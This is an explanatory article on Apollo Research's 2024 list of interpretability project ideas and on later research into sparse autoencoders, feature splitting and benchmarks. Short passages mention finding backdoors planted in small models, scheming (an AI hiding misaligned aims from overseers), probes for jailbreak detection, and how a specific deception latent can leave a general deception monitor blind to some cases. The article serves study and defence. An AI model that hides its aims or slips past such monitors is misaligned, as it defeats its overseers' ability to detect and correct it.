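# Apollo Research's 2024 list of 45+ mechanistic interpretability project ideas

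## What is the list, and what does it show about the field's priorities in 2024?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. On 18 July 2024, Lee Sharkey published *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Sharkey led the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, and four colleagues contributed ideas: Lucius Bushnaq, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Dan Braun and Stefan Heimersheim. Each entry is credited to whoever thought of it. The entries range from a single loose question to a fairly complete experimental design.

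The team gave two reasons for publishing the list. It had recently finished a few projects and, while deciding what to do next, had come up with more ideas than it could take on. (LessWrong's index of the organisation's posts, *Apollo Research (org)*, lists two technical reports from the team in May 2024 and a research agenda by Sharkey in April.) The other reason was the age of the standard list, 200 open problems that Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, had collected about a year and a half earlier, mainly for newcomers. The Apollo team thought many of them no longer reflected the frontier of the field. Nanda agreed in the comments that the old list was "SO out of date", and on 19 July he updated it to note that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders at all.

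That gap shows how fast the field had moved. Nanda had sorted the old problems into nine areas, including circuits in tiny language models, training dynamics, image classifiers and reinforcement learning. Half of Apollo's entries concern a family of tools that Nanda had not mentioned. These tools became popular because of a problem called superposition.

### Features, superposition and circuits

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation. Ideally, each number would have its own meaning. In a layer with only two numbers, for example, the first might rise when the text is in French and the second when it is computer code. Researchers call such properties features, meaning variables that the network itself represents and uses, though they dispute the exact definition.

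Suppose the network also needs to track whether the text mentions a date. It can represent all three features with two numbers by giving each feature its own direction. Put French along (1, 0), code along (−0.5, 0.87) and dates along (−0.5, −0.87), so that the directions are 120 degrees apart. A text that is French with strength 2 then gives the activation (2, 0). To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. It gets 2 for French, −1 for code and −1 for dates. If the next step sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, only French remains, which is correct. Storing more features than there are dimensions, as this layer does, is called superposition.

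The drawback is that features interfere with one another. If French is present at strength 2 and code at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87). The readings are then 1.5 for French and roughly 0 for code, so the code feature is lost. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of arrows almost at right angles to one another, so any two interfere only slightly. The example also shows why it is misleading to interpret single neurons. The first number in the layer rises for French and falls for both code and dates, so it has no single meaning.

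In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah of Anthropic describes a network in terms of features, the weights that connect them, and circuits, which combine the two. In the toy layer, a circuit might run from the French feature through some weights to a later feature that makes French words more likely to come next. Tracing that circuit requires first finding the French feature, which superposition hides.

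### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts an activation x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each unit of its dictionary, and then rebuilds x from that list:

Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and x̂ is a sum of those columns weighted by the entries of f, plus the constant c. Training adjusts all four quantities to make a loss small:

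L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in f, and λ sets its weight. (The columns of D usually keep a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.)

Reconstruction alone would not recover the features. Suppose the columns of D are the three arrows of the toy layer and c is zero. The arrows add up to zero, so the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all rebuild the activation (2, 0) perfectly. Their penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 32λ, so the loss is lowest for the first code, in which only French is active. The penalty also makes the recovered value too low. With λ at 0.2, the loss is lowest when the French unit is 1.9 instead of 2, because the small reconstruction error adds less to the loss than the reduced activity removes.

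The units of the dictionary are called latents. A latent may or may not match a feature of the model, and much of Apollo's list concerns that uncertainty.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, decoder and penalty as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. The first term of its loss therefore becomes ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the layer's actual output and ŷ is the prediction. This makes it an approximation of a step in the network's computation rather than a description of the network's state, which is what an SAE provides. Each transcoder latent reads from one direction and writes to another, which lets researchers follow connections from one layer to the next.

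### What the team proposed

The list has 46 entries if each attributed project is counted once, divided as follows. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders both fall under sparse dictionary learning, the general method of describing data as sums of a few elements from a large learned set.

| Category | Entries | Sharkey | Bushnaq | Goldowsky-Dill | Braun | Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
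| Sparse dictionary learning: transcoders | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Sparse dictionary learning: other | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Applied interpretability | 9 | 7 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Networks built to be interpretable | 3 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Finding features by other means | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Theory | 6 | – | 6 | – | – | – |
| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Engineering | 1 | – | – | 	– | 1 | – |
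| Total | 46 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The names add up to 47 because Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey share one entry.

Half of the list's 46 entries fall under sparse dictionary learning. Seven of the nine applied projects and one of the three on interpretable networks also rely on SAEs, transcoders or the features they produce, which brings the total to 31, about two thirds of the list.

These 23 entries propose a lot of work on a tool that the team did not yet trust. Some are plain engineering, such as faster encoders, better starting weights and a web interface for transcoders. Many others are about whether the output means anything. Heimersheim wanted a test that could distinguish a model's real features from a made-up set of directions that also reconstructs the activations. Goldowsky-Dill, Heimersheim and Sharkey each proposed work on feature splitting, in which several more specific latents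 replace a single latent when researchers train a larger dictionary. Sharkey also listed "What is a feature?" as its own project. Even comparing two SAEs was hard. Braun called for public benchmarks, and a few months earlier Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had acknowledged in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024) that they lacked a gold-standard way to judge a dictionary's quality.

"Applied" has a narrow sense here. Most of the nine projects under that heading apply the tools to another kind of network: AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier; Whisper, the speech recogniser; or Mamba, a language-model design that doesn't use attention. Three try to fully explain something small, such as a tiny language model or how a small transformer predicts the second token of a text from the first. As a demanding check on the tiny model, Bushnaq suggested writing ordinary Python code for every mechanism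 that researchers can locate in its weights, then comparing how well the code and the original model predict text.

Sharkey's proposal to look for a backdoor in a very small model is the only project on the list that tests a safety use. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and a trigger later sets off. The challenge is to find it without access to the data that planted it, and Sharkey mainly wanted to know whether anyone should expect interpretability methods to manage this at all. Safety comes up as a motive only once more, where Sharkey argues that SAEs that need less compute would help with monitoring a model for safety-relevant features. That is very little for an organisation that existed to reduce the risk from deceptive AI. The team probably thought that methods had to improve before anyone could rely on them.

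### How far the list speaks for the field

Olah described the same moment with more confidence in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier, Olah wrote, superposition would have ranked as the field's most important problem. The next would have been scale, meaning how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Progress on superposition had since been "very significant", and Olah turned to what remained:

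- features that the dictionaries still miss
- superposition spread across several layers
- superposition in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text
- interference weights, apparent connections between features that are only a by-product of superposition
- the step from many small mechanisms to the large-scale picture

Olah roughly estimated how many features were still missing. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Its model Claude had also learned about individual coffee shops and street intersections in the city. There were presumably at least a hundred of these per neighbourhood, which implied at least a hundred times as many features. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that had so far picked out only the brighter stars.

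Both agendas cover how complete a dictionary is and superposition across layers, which Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey also wanted to pin down with specific examples. No entry on Apollo's list covers superposition in attention. The sharper difference is that Olah mostly wanted better tools for finding features, while the Apollo team questioned in several entries whether those features really exist. Its doubts did not depend on the size of the dictionary.

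Neither agenda started from a practical safety problem. By December 2025, some researchers in the field had changed their minds about that. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how the Google DeepMind team had given up pursuing complete understanding in favour of measurable tasks linked to concrete safety goals.

Apollo Research's list is good evidence that sparse dictionary learning dominated the field in 2024. Apollo's *18-month update*, from December 2024, called it the primary method for finding features in activations. The update also observed that most interpretability research closely followed the directions of the leading AI companies, so the emphasis on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was hardly unique to Apollo.

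The finer proportions deserve less weight. Sharkey and Bushnaq together proposed 33 of the 46 entries, and all six theory projects are Bushnaq's, so the theory row reflects one person's interests. The team warned that not every member considered every project a high priority, although most entries had more than one supporter. It also attached little importance to its own categories.

The list is also a poor guide to what the team did next. In the December update, Apollo Research reported that the interpretability team had spent the previous six months on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. The list includes neither that work nor the team's applied project of the time, which used a model's internal activity to detect deception. Early results suggested that such detectors could serve as one extra layer of defence but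 were not reliable enough alone. The list contains few safety uses, but this understates the team's interest in them, because a list of this kind naturally leans towards work that its makers are happy to leave to others.

### What became of the team

At the end of 2024, Apollo Research argued that the field needed an organisation outside the frontier companies to improve interpretability methods and test them for weaknesses. It wanted to become that organisation and was looking for a major funder. A philanthropic donor had already commissioned it to design a programme to support the field. To survey the field, Sharkey was leading a review with many other researchers, including some from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. The review appeared in January 2025 as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

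The team then dispersed. Sharkey and Bushnaq now work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where they have continued the parameter decomposition research they began at Apollo, according to their mentor page for the MATS training programme, *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. Heimersheim went to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and left in February 2026; its staff page, *Stefan Heimersheim*, now lists his employer as Google DeepMind. Goldowsky-Dill stayed at Apollo and moved to evaluations, the testing of AI models for dangerous behaviour. That team's job advertisement from autumn 2025, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, lists him as a member and includes the line "We are not hiring for interpretability roles", without giving a reason.

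Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers research on scheming (when an AI system hides misaligned aims from the people overseeing it), monitoring of AI coding agents (including a commercial product called Watcher), and governance, but not interpretability.

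## Did the proposals for improving and testing sparse autoencoders work?

By late 2026, other researchers had tried many of the ideas on Apollo Research's list for training and testing SAEs. Several of the engineering ideas worked, but researchers found it much harder to tell whether they made SAEs more useful.

### Sparsity penalties as assumptions

The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, is called L1. Bushnaq wanted to derive a better one from the way features actually behave. Suppose that an activation x is a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise, and that the strength a of each latent follows some probability distribution p(a), called the prior. If the noise has a variance of ½ in each dimension, the most probable strengths given x are the ones that minimise

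‖x − x̂‖² − Σ log p(aᵢ)

The second term takes the place of the sparsity penalty. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing a prior, because the penalty is the prior's negative logarithm, up to a constant. L1 corresponds to a Laplace distribution and log(1 + a²) to a Cauchy distribution, in which large values are far more common.

| Penalty (for a ≥ 0) | Implied prior, up to a constant | Density at a = 10 relative to a = 1 | Strength recovered when the true one is 10 |
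|---|---|---|---|
| a | e^(−a) (Laplace) | about 1/8,100 | 9.5 |
| log(1 + a²) | 1/(1 + a²) (Cauchy) | about 1/50 | 9.9 |
| 2 log(1 + a) | 1/(1 + a)² | about 1/30 | 9.9 |

The last column assumes that only one latent is active. L1 shrinks every active latent by the same amount, however strong it is, while the other two penalties barely shrink strong ones.

A commenter on the list asked which prior the penalty log(1 + |a|) corresponds to. If the penalty has weight λ, the prior is proportional to (1 + |a|)^(−λ). This can be rescaled into a probability distribution only if the area under the curve is finite. The area from zero upwards is 1/(λ − 1) if λ is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The commenter's penalty has a weight of 1, so it doesn't correspond to any probability distribution. Researchers could still train an SAE with it, but they would lose the probabilistic justification.

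The same commenter wondered whether adding up separate penalties assumes that the latents are independent. It does, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and probabilities multiply only when events are independent. The standard loss also treats successive tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) as unrelated, an assumption that Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) challenged in *Priors in Time*. In two language models, they found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and that the activations filled more dimensions as a text went on. Neither finding fits a prior that is the same for every token. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts as much of each activation as it can from the earlier context and assumes independence only for the remainder. The predictable part picked out event boundaries in stories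 and correctly parsed sentences whose openings mislead the reader about their grammar, both of which existing SAEs had trouble with.

Vision models pose the same problem in space, since neighbouring patches of an image usually show the same object. Shuffling the patches leaves the standard SAE loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour latents that cover a whole object over latents that cover scattered parts of it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, split each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. Their loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the smooth part and encourages them in the local part. On synthetic data with known features, this method recovered the features better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, its latents covered objects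 more completely, but reconstruction was somewhat worse, mostly in fine detail.

This comes close to Bushnaq's proposal because measured activations motivated the form of the penalty. But Mencattini and colleagues kept L1 for the strength of individual latents, and Bushnaq had asked about the distribution of those strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) does propose a distribution for them, a compound Poisson–gamma, which assigns some probability to exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive values. Finding the best strengths under this prior requires searching through combinations of latents, which is intractable. The paper treats using a fixed number of active latents as an approximation. TopK SAEs do this by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. Their popularity probably made finding a better penalty less urgent.

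Not everyone thought a penalty needed a prior behind it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried an extra penalty on latents that fire very often (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). A commenter on the post objected that the penalty corresponded to no mathematical definition. The commenter argued that frequent latents might be parts of a real feature with several dimensions, and that breaking them up could improve the interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model. One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training is fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about, but the commenter doubted that the interpretability scores did.

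### Two-sided features, starting weights and shuffling

An SAE latent can't take negative values. Suppose a model represents sentiment along one direction, with praise at +2 and criticism at −2. A latent pointing towards praise can't reconstruct the criticism, so the SAE needs a second latent pointing the opposite way. Braun had seen such pairs when training SAEs on dense clouds of random points, and wanted to know whether they also occur in language models.

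Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in the list's comments with a check on an SAE of about 256,000 latents trained on GPT-4. Only 286 latents (about 0.1%) had a partner with a cosine similarity below −0.9, where −1 means exactly opposite, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7. Opposing pairs therefore exist but waste very few of the SAE's latents. The check could miss some two-sided features, for example if one side had split into several more specific latents, none pointing exactly the opposite way.

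One of Braun's questions about training was whether it helps to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially reads from the same direction it writes to. Gao said it helps "tremendously" because far fewer latents end up dead, meaning they never activate.

Another proposal concerned shuffling. Researchers usually mix activations from many texts before training, but an end-to-end SAE, which learns to preserve the network's final output, has to process whole passages in order. Gao was confident that training without shuffling eventually reaches the same result if the learning rate and batch size are right, but expected it to be substantially less efficient. Another commenter doubted that the difference would be substantial, because a batch of 131,072 tokens split into 64-token passages would still contain 2,048 different passages. Gao put the chance of a substantial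 loss of efficiency at 80%, since a batch of similar activations is like a smaller batch that takes as much compute as a full one. Nobody in the exchange settled the question with an experiment, though the strong influence of context that Lubana and colleagues later measured supports Gao's view.

Braun also asked how much end-to-end training an SAE needs if it is first trained the ordinary way. It seems to need very little. Adam Karvonen found in 2025 that finishing ordinary training with a short end-to-end fine-tune gives gains comparable to those from full end-to-end training.

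### Mixture-of-experts SAEs

Sharkey's proposal for faster SAEs targeted the encoder, which does far more computation than the decoder. For example, an SAE on the 768-dimensional activations of the small language model GPT-2 might have 24,576 latents, with 32 active at a time. The decoder adds up only 32 columns, which takes about 25,000 multiplications. The encoder has to compute all 24,576 values to find the 32 largest, which takes about 19 million. A mixture of experts avoids most of this work by dividing the dictionary into sections and searching only one.

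Mudide, Engels and colleagues built such a system in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A small router multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row per expert and converts the results into probabilities. It sends the activation to the most probable expert, which is a small TopK SAE. The expert's output is multiplied by its probability, which lets training adjust the router as well. An additional loss term encourages the router to use all the experts equally, since otherwise some would go unused. With 16 experts, the dictionary above divides into sections of 1,536 latents, and the encoder does about a sixteenth of the computation.

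For the same reconstruction error, Switch SAEs often needed only about a tenth of the training compute of an ordinary TopK SAE. With the same number of latents, however, their error was higher. Several experts have to learn the same common features, because features don't divide neatly into groups that never occur together. Between 5% and 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs. The gap in error narrowed as the SAEs grew, and saving compute matters most for large SAEs.

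The first version of this work appeared as a forum post four days after Apollo's list. Sharkey commented there that he hadn't known about it, so he and Mudide had reached the idea independently. He also predicted the duplication, and another commenter suggested keeping one expert always on to handle the common features. One commenter noted that the released code seemed to run the encoder for every expert and then discard the results it didn't need, so the savings on the graphs were calculated, and that code did not achieve them. The commenter still expected the results to hold for a proper implementation, but wanted to see measurements in hours of GPU time, because memory speed might be the real limit. Mudide replied that a version spreading the experts across processors was under way.

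Sharkey also wanted to learn about the structure of features from how the router sorts them. The results on this are limited. Mudide and colleagues found that the experts specialise moderately.

### Public benchmarks

Braun wanted a central place where researchers could upload SAEs for evaluation, and suggested hosting it on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, with the results posted on Neuronpedia, and the suite became the standard. In May 2026 Chanin, one of its co-authors, audited the reliability of most of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

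| Measure | What it tests | Result of Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Does the model still predict text well when the SAE's output replaces the activation? | Separates similar SAEs |
| Sparse probing | Can a few latents identify a known concept? | Tracks true quality; a version with more datasets is the most reliable |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent well enough to predict when it fires? | Repeatable, but can't separate similar SAEs |
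| RAVEL | Can an edit change one fact about a city, say, and leave the others alone? | One of its scores separates similar SAEs |
| Feature absorption | Does a general latent fail where a more specific one takes over? | Not audited |
| Unlearning | Can turning down latents remove hazardous biology knowledge and nothing else? | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does deleting a few latents remove a classifier's bias? | Unfit for use |
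| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting one concept's latents leave classifiers for other concepts intact? | Unfit for use |

The main finding of Karvonen and colleagues was that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, which most new designs were meant to achieve, did not reliably improve the other scores. The clearest example was Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsity levels. Larger dictionaries made most designs worse at keeping concepts apart, probably because of feature splitting, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

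The audit weakens this result. Chanin advises against using two of the measures at all, and both are among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Scores for targeted probe perturbation fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. For spurious correlation removal, Chanin built a perfect SAE for synthetic data with known features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 latents instead of ten, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Matryoshka SAEs are still ahead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, which is a decent case for them.

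Small improvements are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design three times each, with different random seeds. The variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. Since researchers typically improve SAEs through small changes, some of the reported progress may well be noise.

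A newer benchmark, *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), doesn't solve this. It compares latents on 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, so it doesn't need a language model as judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability scores, but the researchers had tuned the formula to maximise this agreement. Without tuning, the correlation was 0.55. Agreement with SAEBench is also weak evidence for a benchmark if SAEBench can't separate similar SAEs.

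### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit came from a study whose results were bad for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested them on probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a headline made the front page. Across 113 datasets, it compared SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples, with methods that used the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the best method for each dataset on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score.

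With plenty of data, using SAE probes made the score slightly worse, as expected, because an SAE loses some information. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better when data were scarce or unbalanced, since a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead, but the probes made no difference there. With mislabelled examples or unfamiliar kinds of text, plain logistic regression beat the SAE probes.

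Several promising results disappeared once the researchers improved the baselines. When SAE probes could use every token in a text instead of only the last, they won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use every token. Kantamneni and Engels reported in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer SAE designs brought no significant improvement. They found the SAEs convenient for spotting flaws in datasets, such as a tendency for AI-written texts to end in a full stop, though logistic regression could reveal the same flaws with more effort.

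The Google DeepMind team chose a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests. It trained probes on prompts that included some jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) and tested them on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks, and further SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

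Smith and colleagues paused fundamental SAE research partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also found SAEs inadequate for steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the few successes seemed rather contrived. The team continued to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing test measured the wrong thing. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, because using only a few concepts doesn't guarantee that a classifier will generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had removed a gender bias from a classifier of professions by deleting the latents that appeared to concern gender, without using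 any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that this suggested the task was easier than it had looked. A DeepMind researcher replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a linear probe can find it and SAEs can't.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are for cases where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, such as finding out what predicts a health outcome or what biases a model. In the failed tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. This is a reasonable defence, and the DeepMind team largely agreed that SAEs look most promising for discovery. But it is a much smaller claim than the original hope that SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts.

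Even the smaller claim needs a comparison with simpler techniques that don't require access to a model's internals. One member of the DeepMind team was unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than these techniques do. Marks had seen an exercise at Anthropic where teams had to work out what was wrong with a model. SAEs helped, but searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good baseline.

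## Are the features that sparse autoencoders find the model's own?

Even an SAE that passed every practical test might describe a network using features that the network doesn't use. Goldowsky-Dill, Heimersheim and Sharkey each raised a version of this doubt in Apollo's list. It matters for safety because some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use them to check, for example, that the model will never lie, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Such a check only works if the features reflect the model rather than the SAE's dictionary size or random seed.

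*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the ideal units "canonical", meaning that they are unique (there is only one correct set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none of them breaks down into simpler ones).

### Why latents split

Feature splitting was the first sign that the features SAEs find might not be the model's own. In one early case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Goldowsky-Dill offered two explanations. The model might have one continuous feature, which larger SAEs divide more finely. Or it might have many separate features with similar causes and effects, which a small SAE combines.

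Temperature looks like a case of the first kind. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a curved surface of activations for temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather at one end and another fires for extreme heat at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the surface, but no single latent shows the whole range.

The two explanations make different predictions. If there are 50 separate features, splitting should stop once the SAE has found all 50, whereas a continuous feature can be split ever more finely. A commenter on the list objected that the explanations are really one, because every feature is strictly discrete, since computers store numbers with limited precision, but also roughly continuous, since replacing those numbers with exact ones would hardly change the network's behaviour. That is true of the numbers, but it doesn't change the predictions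 about splitting.

Bushnaq guessed that digits have a continuous shape too. If a model adds numbers digit by digit, the ten digits might lie in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 5 to 7 would mean moving five steps from 7, past 0, to 2, and passing 0 would signal a carry. Researchers had already found the months of the year on a circle, and Leask and colleagues cite a cluster of GPT-2 latents that together reconstruct the days of the week as a cycle. These results make the guess plausible, but they don't test it for digits.

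Heimersheim's entry on splitting also raised the possibility that the specific latents in a large SAE are composites of simpler features. He explained this in *stefanhex's shortform*, a thread of notes under his username, using the example of a latent for deception in exams. Once an SAE has such a latent, its general deception latent can stop firing on exam cases, so anyone using the general latent to monitor for deception would miss them.

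### How a sparsity penalty favours composites

Sharkey's example on the list shows why this could happen. Suppose an SAE has latents for mathematics and physics, and a larger one splits them into "topology in mathematics", "topology in physics", "high dimensions in mathematics" and "high dimensions in physics". Four general latents (mathematics, physics, topology and high dimensions) could describe the same texts, but two would have to fire each time, whereas only one of the combined latents has to fire.

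Suppose all four general directions are at right angles and have length 1, and a text on topology in mathematics produces the sum of two of them. The general latents rebuild this sum with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The combined latent points halfway between the two directions and rebuilds the sum with a single activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower for the combined latent, even if the network only ever uses the general directions.

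However, the combined latents take up more of the dictionary. With m subjects and n topics, there are m × n combined latents and m + n general ones.

| Subjects | Topics | General latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 200 |

A small SAE therefore has to use general latents, while a large one also has room for latents that represent combinations. The commenter who objected to Goldowsky-Dill's distinction made much the same prediction.

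Sharkey also asked whether the direction that turns "mathematics" into "topology in mathematics" also turns "physics" into "topology in physics". In this toy case it does. Subtracting "high dimensions in mathematics" from "topology in mathematics" gives exactly the same result as the same subtraction for physics. Sharkey suggested looking for such regularities by running a second round of dictionary learning on the latents' directions.

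### Taking latents apart

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) did this in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, which appeared five weeks after the list. Sharkey and Nanda supervised and co-authored the work, which was probably already under way when the list came out. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The researchers took an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on GPT-2, and fitted 2,304 meta-latents to its decoder directions, using about four for each direction.

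The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German words, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether such decompositions are informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

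The post also came close to answering Sharkey's question. One latent for the word "talk" split into seven in a larger SAE, and all seven shared a meta-latent for talking. Most also had other meta-latents, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for commands at the start of a sentence. This looks like the shared structure Sharkey had in mind, but the researchers trained this particular meta-SAE on eight SAEs of different sizes, which probably made general meta-latents more likely.

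Meta-latents also allowed finer edits. Swapping selected meta-latents made GPT-2 favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while still placing the city in Japan, whereas swapping the whole Tokyo latent for the Paris latent changed all these facts about Tokyo together. But the test covered only three cities, and the researchers found the edits by trying every combination. One edit that made the model place Tokyo in France relied partly on a meta-latent for words containing "us", which is hard to explain.

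The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest might be noise, or it might be information specific to Einstein. A commenter on the post noted that a smaller, lossy dictionary might summarise even a perfect SAE if it could ignore rare features with little added error. One of the researchers replied that ideal units would have no structure among them for a meta-SAE to find, though such units might not exist.

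Leask and colleagues tested the completeness of SAEs by stitching, which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already in the smaller SAE and had to replace its counterparts there instead. On GPT-2, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE had no close counterpart in a 768-latent one, including a latent that fired on the phrase "make sure".

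So the small SAEs were incomplete, and the larger ones contained latents that weren't atomic. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size is likely to give canonical units. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear with scale.

Matryoshka SAEs, which did well on several benchmarks, address part of the problem by using nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation on their own. With ten subjects and 20 topics, an inner dictionary of 30 latents is too small to hold all 200 combinations, so it has to learn the general directions, which the outer dictionaries also contain. This probably explains why these SAEs kept concepts apart better as they grew. Researchers still have to choose the dictionary sizes, so the method offers several levels of detail without showing which the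 network uses.

### Do different SAEs find the same features?

Some features appear in almost every image network. Edge detectors, for example, appear in convolutional networks, vision transformers and brains. Sharkey proposed looking for features that recur as reliably in language models of different sizes and designs, and hoped that knowing them in advance would speed up SAE training.

Paulo and Belrose ran an easier test, training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

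Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Overlap increased with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries.

The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So any single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

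SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common. Latents must recur across runs to be canonical units, but this doesn't prove that they are canonical, because a penalty that favours composites could lead every run to the same composites. SAEs can also agree simply because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, which probably explains some of the matches that another group had found between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

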